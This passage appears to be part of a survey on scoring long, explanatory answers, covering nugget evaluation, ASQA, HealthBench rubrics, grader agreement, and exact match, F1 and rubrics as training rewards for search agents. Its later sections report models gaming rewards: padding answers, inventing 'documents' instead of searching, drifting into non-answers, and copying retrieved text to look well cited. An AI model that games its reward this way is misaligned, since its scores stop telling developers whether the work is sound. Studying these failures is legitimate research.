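Automatic scoring and human marking rank whole systems in a similar order. Kendall's tau between the fully automatic ranking and the human ranking was 0.887 when assessors had edited the model's list of nuggets, and 0.727 when they had written their own. But when Pradeep and colleagues ranked the answers to one question at a time, the average correlation was only 0.490 with edited lists. They consider the method inadequate for finding what is wrong with individual answers.

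Having people work on the list helps. When an assessor edited the nuggets and the model only marked the answers, the correlation for single questions rose to 0.662. Editing took about an hour per question, compared with about two and a half hours to write a list from scratch. Once a list exists, a model can use it to mark any number of answers.

### Longer questions at TREC 2025

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the next evaluation, which used requests several sentences long. In one, the user wants to know how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes. The best score from human marking was 0.39, so even the top system fully stated fewer than two-fifths of the vital facts.

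When the newer GPT-4.1 marked the same answers against the same edited lists, it gave all 20 human-marked submissions higher scores than people had, and the top two changed places. A year earlier, GPT-4o had been stricter than the assessors. A score of 0.50 may therefore mean different things from different markers.

The organizers also divided each request into topics and reported how many each answer covered. An answer covers a topic if it fully supports at least one of the topic's nuggets. For example, stating that athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial is enough to cover "Athlete compensation issues", even if the answer never explains why pay is unequal.

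In a separate check for unsupported claims, an assessor or a model compares each sentence with the source it cites and gives it 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose the reversed answer about ice cites a physics textbook in both sentences. The first sentence is true, and the second joins true facts with a false "therefore", so a careful assessor might give them 1 and 0.5, for an average of 0.75. This check can catch the reversal, but the second sentence loses only half a point for the false causal link.

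### Short answers hidden in long ones

*ASQA* (2022) presents a dataset of factual questions that have more than one reading. A good answer gives the facts for each reading and explains how they differ. The dataset has 4,353 training and 948 development questions, and its written answers average 65 words and cover an average of 3.4 short answers, according to *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (2023).

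Suppose that the question is who ruled France in 1830. Charles X was king until the July Revolution, and Louis-Philippe replaced him. The scoring would go like this:

1. Treat the system's long answer as a passage, and give it to a small model trained on SQuAD 2.0. *PreWoMe* (2023) identifies this model as a version of RoBERTa.
2. Ask this model a precise question for each reading, such as who ruled at the start of 1830 and who ruled at the end.
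3. Compare each span it picks out with the stored short answer using token F1, and average the results. This average is called Disambig-F1.
4. Calculate ROUGE-L for the whole answer against two human answers, and keep the higher score.
5. Combine the two measures:

$$\text{DR} = \sqrt{\text{Disambig-F1} \times \text{ROUGE-L}}.$$

The system can write freely, but a model then extracts short answers from its text, as in SQuAD, and these are scored with token F1. An answer saying that Louis-Philippe's accession provoked the July Revolution, which drove out Charles X, reverses cause and effect. The model can still find both kings' names in it, so Disambig-F1 can be 1. With a ROUGE-L of 0.36, the combined score, which is the geometric mean of the two, would then be 0.60.

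This is a sensible way to grade ASQA's questions, which ask for facts, because it checks that an answer covers every reading of the question and doesn't need a person to read each new answer. It is much less suitable for explanations. The question "What makes ice float?" might expose the reversed answer, which gives no cause of floating, but only if the small model returned no answer instead of extracting a likely phrase such as "hydrogen bonds".

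### HealthBench and its criteria

A rubric can include requirements that aren't facts, and it can take away points for mistakes. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a set of 5,000 conversations about health. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries helped to develop it. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, and a typical conversation has about 11. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

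$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all the criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}.$$

An invented rubric for the ice question could have these four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Sound answer | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than liquid water | +3 | Met | Met |
| States that hydrogen bonds hold ice in an open lattice | +3 | Met | Met |
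| Explains that ice floats because it is less dense | +4 | Met | Not met |
| Treats floating as a cause of the low density | −5 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 10/10 = 1.00 | 1/10 = 0.10 |

With only the two factual criteria, both answers would score 6/6. Adding the criterion about why ice floats lowers the reversed answer to 6/10, the same score as an answer that lists the two facts without an explanation. Only the negative criterion makes reversing the cause score lower than omitting it, and the rubric's writer has to anticipate that mistake. If the sound answer also included the false claim that trapped air is the main reason ice floats, it would still score 1.00, because no criterion mentions air.

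A small change in a criterion's wording can also change which answers meet it. If the third criterion were "Connects the density of ice with floating", the reversed answer would meet it.

Who writes the rubric can also change the score. A chemist may want to know why ice floats when most solids sink in their own liquid, which makes hydrogen bonds essential to the answer. A physics teacher may want to know why ice floats when a stone sinks, which makes displaced water more important. The two questions have different contrast classes, in van Fraassen's term. An answer that explains displacement well but omits hydrogen bonds scores only 0.70 on the rubric above, although it would probably satisfy the teacher.

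*GAPS* (2025) similarly objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a clear reason for putting one above another. Its own benchmark derives criteria from official clinical guidelines, so others can check the source of each one. But a guideline may state what doctors should do without explaining why it works, in which case the criteria won't require an explanation either.

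### How well graders agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 physician judgments of whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as physicians with each other. The judge's macro F1, which averages how well it identifies met and unmet criteria, was 0.709.

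Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed about borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Better questions could therefore reduce disagreement a little, but these problems explained only about 3% of its variation.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, reports that difficult cases often involved plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency. Explanations often leave the links between facts implicit. If an answer reads "Ice is less dense than water. It floats", one grader may accept it as an explanation of why ice floats, and another may see only two facts.

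Criteria that combine several requirements are also a problem. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a model judge flagged 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of questions from clinicians, for having more than one requirement. It flagged 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. These figures depend on the judge, which can also be wrong. The usual remedy is to split a criterion into simpler ones, but this can lose the causal link in an explanation. If "ice floats because it is less dense" is split into "ice floats" and "ice is less dense", the reversed answer, "ice is less dense because it floats", meets both criteria.

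### Scores and length

An answer that mentions more things has more chances to meet a positive criterion, so OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its later report on GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
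|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest unadjusted score and the lowest adjusted score. Its answers average 2,222 characters over the limit, so the length penalty lowers its score by 13.3 points. The penalty is a reasonable precaution, but it is the same for every question, so a long answer loses points even if the question needs a long explanation.

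Adjusted HealthBench scores have hardly risen from GPT-5 to Astra. In the Astra report, OpenAI (2026) suggests that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional has 525 cases, each with criteria written by physicians. Astra's adjusted score on it was 64.7 and GPT-5's was 46.2.

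The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors' own answers scored only 43.7, although the doctors had unlimited time and internet access. The models may have written better answers, but doctors writing for colleagues may also lose rubric points for leaving out things that seem obvious.

### Errors that the criteria don't mention

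Medical rubrics can miss errors much as the ice rubric misses the claim about trapped air. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took OpenAI's o3 model's answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. They had another model insert one error into each answer and leave the rest unchanged, then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, wrong diagnoses and invented studies. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

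On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie between the two versions. In one example, an answer that recommended a hundred times the right dose scored about the same as the safe one. Farrow and colleagues also counted how often the original scored higher, with a tie counting as half. A perfect rubric would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599, and HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per question, was close to 0.5.

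The rubrics worked best when a criterion named the fact that the error had changed. General criteria about accuracy were much less useful, because the judge had to know or work out what was wrong. In a separate test with more detailed rubrics, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria about specific facts, and ties on the hardest errors rose from 3.6% to 39%.

None of the 13 error types is a reversal of cause and effect, so the study is indirect evidence about explanations. But criteria that check individual facts would probably be no better at detecting reversals, since a reversal can leave all those facts unchanged.

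Farrow and colleagues also tried searching the web to check each claim in an answer. On 380 pairs that had tied, the method flagged the inserted error about 78% of the time. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked whether those claims were wrong. For an explanation, the result depends heavily on how the program divides the answer into claims. If it divides the reversed answer into "ice floats", "ice has an open lattice" and "ice is less dense than water", all three claims are true, so checking them cannot reveal the mistake.

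### Rubrics for research reports

Rubrics are also common in tests of "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives results for ResearchRubrics, which has 101 prompts and 2,593 expert-written criteria. Another benchmark in the report is based on investigative articles by experts and has 9,430 criteria. Its makers used a program to draft the criteria, then spent over 400 hours on expert review. If the total was close to 400 hours, reviewers spent an average of about two and a half minutes on each criterion, which is enough to check a fact but not much time to consider how an explanation might go wrong.

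Experts wrote the 4,014 criteria in *LifeSearch* (2026), an average of 19.8 per task. About 40% include a specific number, event or document, which makes them easier to check. For recommendations and other open tasks, the criteria allow several valid answers and cover how well a report compares the options.

ResearchQA is much larger, with 21,400 questions in 75 fields. Its criteria come partly from published survey articles. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average of about 7.5 criteria per question and describes the score as the share of criteria that an answer meets. Using existing articles makes it possible to cover this many questions, but ties the criteria to what those articles discuss.

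Some benchmarks use the same criteria for every report. *DEER* (2025) has 46 criteria in 25 groups, including that a report must state its scope and limits. In *Dr. Bench* (2025), a report gets 2 points if it can "demonstrate logical reasoning such as cause-effect or comparison". The reversed answer about ice would arguably earn both points, since it gives a clear chain of cause and effect, even though the direction is wrong.

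*RubricAtlas* (2026) checks whether an agent's report completes recurring types of analysis drawn from expert reports. It does not score the validity of the report's arguments, because its general rules for judging validity need more testing. Leaving validity out is better than measuring it unreliably, but a high score then shows that a report attempted an analysis and gives little evidence that its reasoning is sound.

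### Judging the whole answer

A judge that reads the whole answer without a fixed list could catch the claim about trapped air, because it can use information about ice that a list might omit. Researchers often test automatic scorers against human preferences, as Xu and colleagues did with 3,478 comparisons of long answers. Their experts tended to prefer the longer answer, so a model judge trained to match such preferences may also favor longer answers.

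Automatic scores can agree with experts about which systems are better but still disagree with them about individual answers. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares experts' preferences with the overall score from ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that averages four automatic measures of long answers. With one unusual system left out, the correlation across systems was 0.70. For individual answers it was only 0.25, rising to 0.36 where the experts agreed with each other. The automatic scores may be partly at fault, but an overall preference is also a crude standard, because it doesn't show whether an expert chose an answer for its clarity or its reasoning.

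Some judges therefore rate different qualities separately. DeepResearch Bench has 100 research tasks designed by experts, and its judge compares each report with a reference report on coverage, insight, following instructions and readability. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) describes the insight rating as covering how deeply a report "analyzes causes, impacts, and trends". This is closer to a test of explanation than most of the criteria above. But a single rating covers all three, so a report that describes trends well and explains their causes badly could still score fairly well. The judge model also sets how much each quality counts for each task, so the score depends on which qualities it treats as important.

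*HIVMedQA* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to grade answers about HIV care from 1 to 5, with separate marks for comprehension, reasoning, recall of knowledge, bias and possible harm. Separate marks suit explanations well because, in principle, the reversed answer about ice should get a high mark for recall and a low one for reasoning.

One real answer, from a small model asked how often patients must take HIV drugs, got the relationship backward and suggested taking them less often as the amount of virus in the body increases. Its average mark was 1.8. This shows that a judge can detect such a mistake, but it isn't a strong test of causal reasoning, because the judge had a reference answer written by experts and the bad advice would have contradicted it on a matter of fact.

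To check that the judge gave good answers high marks, the researchers had GPT-4o reword the reference answers and then grade the reworded versions. The average marks ranged from 4.71 to 5.00. However, the researchers had chosen the grading instructions partly because they produced the highest marks for the reworded answers. GPT-4o was also grading its own wording, so the test can't rule out a bias toward its own style. The researchers left GPT-4o out of the models they compared, so it did not grade its own answers in the main results.

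Without the reference answers, the judge's marks rose by an average of 0.73 points, with the smallest rise, 0.38, for the weakest model. Judges of short answers were also too lenient without a reference. But, as in Hanson's example of the road accident, a judge whose only reference explains hydrogen bonds may mark down the physics teacher's correct answer about displaced water.

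## Exact match and F1 as training rewards

Exact match and F1 take little compute, which matters even more in training than in testing. The system in *DeepResearcher* (2025) makes 4,096 practice attempts at each training step, 16 for each of 256 questions, and every attempt needs a score. Many developers therefore train models on the same scores they report.

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. For a model that can search, one attempt goes like this:

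1. The model reads a question and writes some reasoning.
2. If it writes a search query between special markers, the program pauses it, runs the search and adds the results to the text.
3. The model continues, searches again if it chooses to, and writes its answer in a separate field.
4. The program compares the text in that field with the stored answer and gives the attempt a score, called the reward.

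In a common version of the method, the model makes several attempts at each question. The training algorithm then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If all the attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question, even if every answer was wrong.

### Search-R1

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the exact match of the final answer as the entire reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with Wikipedia as the source, then tested the models on those two datasets and five others, including TriviaQA and MuSiQue. The table shows average exact match over the seven datasets.

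| Method | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| Same kind of training, without search | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Search once, then answer, no extra training | 30.4 | 27.0 |
| Search-R1 | 43.1 | 32.5 |

On TriviaQA, which was not in the training data, the larger model scored 63.8, compared with 58.5 for searching once.

Since the test used the same measure as the reward, some of the gain could come from learning how the references are worded. The examples in InstructGPT's prompt had that effect on Natural Questions. But wording can't explain the whole gain, because the model trained without search had the same chance to learn it and scored far lower.

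*DeepResearcher* also reports a model judge's verdicts, which offer a way to check this. On Natural Questions, the judge accepted 60.0% of Search-R1's answers and 59.6% of those from a model that searched once. On TriviaQA it accepted 76.2% and 75.8%, but on HotpotQA it accepted 63.0% and 43.8%. The samples and prompts differ from those of Jin and colleagues, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that the training improves multi-step search, but that much of the gain on simpler questions comes from how the answers are worded.

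Other systems use F1 as the reward. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, first reward a model just for searching, then switch to F1 with a penalty for badly formatted output. *DeepResearcher* also uses F1, with TriviaQA and HotpotQA among its training sets, and notes that long answers may need a more sophisticated reward. *SearchGym* (2026) trains with F1 but tests its models with a judge, to compare meanings instead of strings.

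### What the formulas favor

One example question in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is who defined the function of management as POSDCORB, an acronym for tasks such as planning and budgeting. The reference answer is "Luther Gulick". The other answers here are invented.

| Text in the answer field | Correct? | EM reward | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luther Gulick | Yes | 1 | 1.00 |
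| Luther Halsey Gulick | Yes | 0 | 0.80 |
| Martin Luther | No | 0 | 0.50 |
| Luther Gulick defined the functions of management as POSDCORB | Yes | 0 | 0.40 |
| Luther Gulick, who thought the word "management" had lost its specific content and wanted to list what a chief executive does | Yes | 0 | 0.19 |

Suppose these are a model's five attempts at the question. The average EM reward is 0.20, so training makes the bare name more likely and the other four answers less likely. The average F1 reward is 0.58, so training with F1 also makes Gulick's full name more likely. The correct sentence and the explanation become less likely under both rewards, and the explanation gets a lower F1 reward than "Martin Luther".

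The bare name is a good answer to this question. The same arithmetic does more harm when a question asks for a reason. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists a question about why there were no Soviet medals in 1984, with the reference answer "their nations boycotted games". A model answered "Boycott" and got an F1 of 0. "The Soviet Union boycotted the Games" would get 0.50. Adding "in return for the American boycott of the Moscow Games in 1980" would lower the score to 0.22, although the longer answer explains much more.

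F1 can also reward hedging. Suppose a model is unsure which of two people is the answer, and each has a two-word name. If it writes both names, its exact match score is always 0, but two of its four words match the reference, so its F1 is 4/6, or 0.67, whichever person is right. Naming both therefore gives a higher expected F1 whenever the model is less than two-thirds sure of its first choice.

Exact match and F1 give no credit for admitting ignorance. A wrong answer and no answer both score 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than not answering.

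### What happened in training

Some results are consistent with the formulas. When Xu, Lu and colleagues trained the same model on each reward, its answers early in training had an average length of 2.85 under F1 and 2.42 under exact match. Both averages are very short, and the difference fits the fact that F1 penalizes an extra word less than exact match does. Song and colleagues also tried rewarding any answer that contained the reference, and the model often padded its answers with irrelevant information.

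Exact match and F1 favor guessing over giving no answer, but the model that Xu, Lu and colleagues trained on F1 increasingly stopped answering. The accuracy of the answers it did give stayed fairly steady. The researchers attribute the collapse to F1 giving a missing answer the same score as a wrong one. But exact match does the same, and the model they trained on it with the same prompt remained stable. With a different prompt, training on exact match also ended in refusals such as "I cannot answer". The equal scores may allow the collapse, but they don't explain when it happens. Deducting 0.1 for giving no answer and 0.1 for not searching prevented it.

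*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a much smaller model, trained three times with each reward. The table shows its results alongside those of the two earlier comparisons.

| Experiment | Trained on EM | Trained on F1 | Measure used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher, 7 billion parameters | 39.7 | 60.6 | Answer contains the reference |
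| Search-R1 setup, 7 billion | 42.2 | 39.1 | EM |
| Search-R1 setup, 3 billion | 29.7 | 28.8 | EM |
| Small search agent, 0.8 billion | 27.1 | 30.5 | EM |

The first row shows a large gap but doesn't compare the rewards fairly, because Song and colleagues gave −1 for an answer that failed exact match, while the lowest F1 reward was 0. In the Search-R1 setup, the two small deductions raised the F1-trained models' scores to 42.9 and 32.1, slightly above those of the models trained on exact match, so neither reward is reliably better.

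In the smallest model, training on exact match seems mainly to have made attempts less likely to end with an answer. On multi-step questions, 22.8% of attempts by models trained on exact match ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% for models trained on F1. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the models trained on exact match were right slightly more often. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that a small model matches a reference exactly so rarely that in most groups every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing. They did not record the data needed to test this. Exact match came last in all three runs when they compared the models at the same point in training, but in only two when they used the longest training available for each run.

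They also tested a version of F1 that gives 0.1 to a wrong answer in the right format. In one run, this version had the highest peak training reward of the three and the lowest peak share of exact matches. A rising reward can therefore mean only that the model is putting more of its wrong answers in the right format.

### Model judges as rewards

A model judge can accept "Luther Halsey Gulick" and reject "Martin Luther". When Wan and colleagues replaced F1 as the training reward with a judge that compares each answer with the reference, the trained model scored substantially higher. They measured the improvement with a closely related judge, which agreed with the first on 97.6% of answers, so some of the gain could come from the model learning what such judges accept. However, they also checked 100 of the test judge's verdicts by hand and found strong agreement.

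Their best system averaged 71.1, compared with 61.4 for the one trained on F1. The gap also reflects a different training algorithm, better data and a way to recover from errors, so it overstates the judge's contribution.

The judge removes much of the penalty for wording, but the questions still have short answers. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that real users ask more abstract questions, which have many possible answers of varying quality and are much harder to reward.

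### Reasoning outside the answer field

In all these systems, the model writes its reasoning outside the answer field, so explanations there do not lower its reward. The Search-R1 prompt has the model reason first, then give an answer "without detailed illustrations". *ReSearch* (2025) calculates F1 only on the text inside a box at the end. The model's reasoning may even get longer as training continues, as it did in *DeepResearcher*.

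But the reward doesn't depend on that explanation either. If a model reasons that the answer is Gulick because he was a famous soul singer, and then writes "Luther Gulick" as its answer, it gets the full reward. Search-R1 trains on HotpotQA but doesn't use the dataset's supporting facts to check the evidence.

When evidence went unchecked, some of the models Song and colleagues trained wrote their own "documents" without running a search. A Llama-based model trained without the first stage skipped searching entirely and answered from memory. Stricter format rules stopped the invented documents, but format rules can't show whether a model understood the documents it found.

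Some newer rewards score the search itself, but still by reference to the short answer. *R-Search* (2025) adds a reward for evidence, which is also an F1 score against the reference. *AutoSearch* (2026) has the model give a provisional answer after each search and rewards any improvement over its best F1 so far. If the provisional answers score 0.5, 1 and 1, the third search earns nothing from this reward, even if it found a better source that confirmed the answer or explained why it was true.

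### Rubrics as rewards

Developers have started to use rubric scores as rewards for long answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that exact match is a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer match the reference.

One of their training questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and why. The reference answer is only "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene." A language model turned this into seven criteria, one of which requires the answer to explain how the polarity of the two liquids causes the difference. In the version of their method that adds up the criteria, an answer that copies the reference meets two of the seven, because it names the better solvent and avoids a common mistake. Exact match would give this answer a reward of 1, but here it gets 1.9/5.3, or 0.36, and the model has to explain the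 difference in solubility to get a higher reward.

However, the rubric's quality depends on the language model that wrote it. The question also asks about "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and the model copied the word into a criterion worth 13% of the reward.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. In their best method, a judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark. Compared with training on marks from a judge that had no rubric or reference answer, this method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is arguably better evidence, because HealthBench is scored by rubric and the researchers used the same judge model in training and testing. The method also had a small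 but consistent advantage over training on marks from a judge that saw the reference answer.

In a further test, leaving out the criteria about likely mistakes left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2. The researchers suggest that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter. This is a problem for how and why questions, where such criteria can catch an explanation that reverses cause and effect.

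In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) update the rubrics during training. A language model compares several answers to the same question and adds criteria for their strengths and weaknesses. Their 8-billion-parameter model first learned from examples written by GPT-5. Training on rubric rewards then raised its average score on four tests of long answers from 53.9 to 65.6. Training on short answers clearly didn't teach Search-R1 to write good long ones. It averaged 14.9 on the same tests and −0.1 on HealthBench. The reward can't explain the whole gap between the two models, because Search-R1 started from a different model and doesn't give citations, which one of the tests requires.

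Other developers have adopted similar rewards. In the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), a judge scores whole research reports against a rubric, and the scores are the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open ones. That work got better results with the combination than with either method alone.

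Models can also game rubrics. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word, which makes citations look more precise. Their method can add a criterion that penalizes copying, but only if the language model that writes the criteria detects it. The method also drops any added criterion on which all the current answers score the same, so if every answer about ice reversed the cause, it would discard a new criterion against that mistake.
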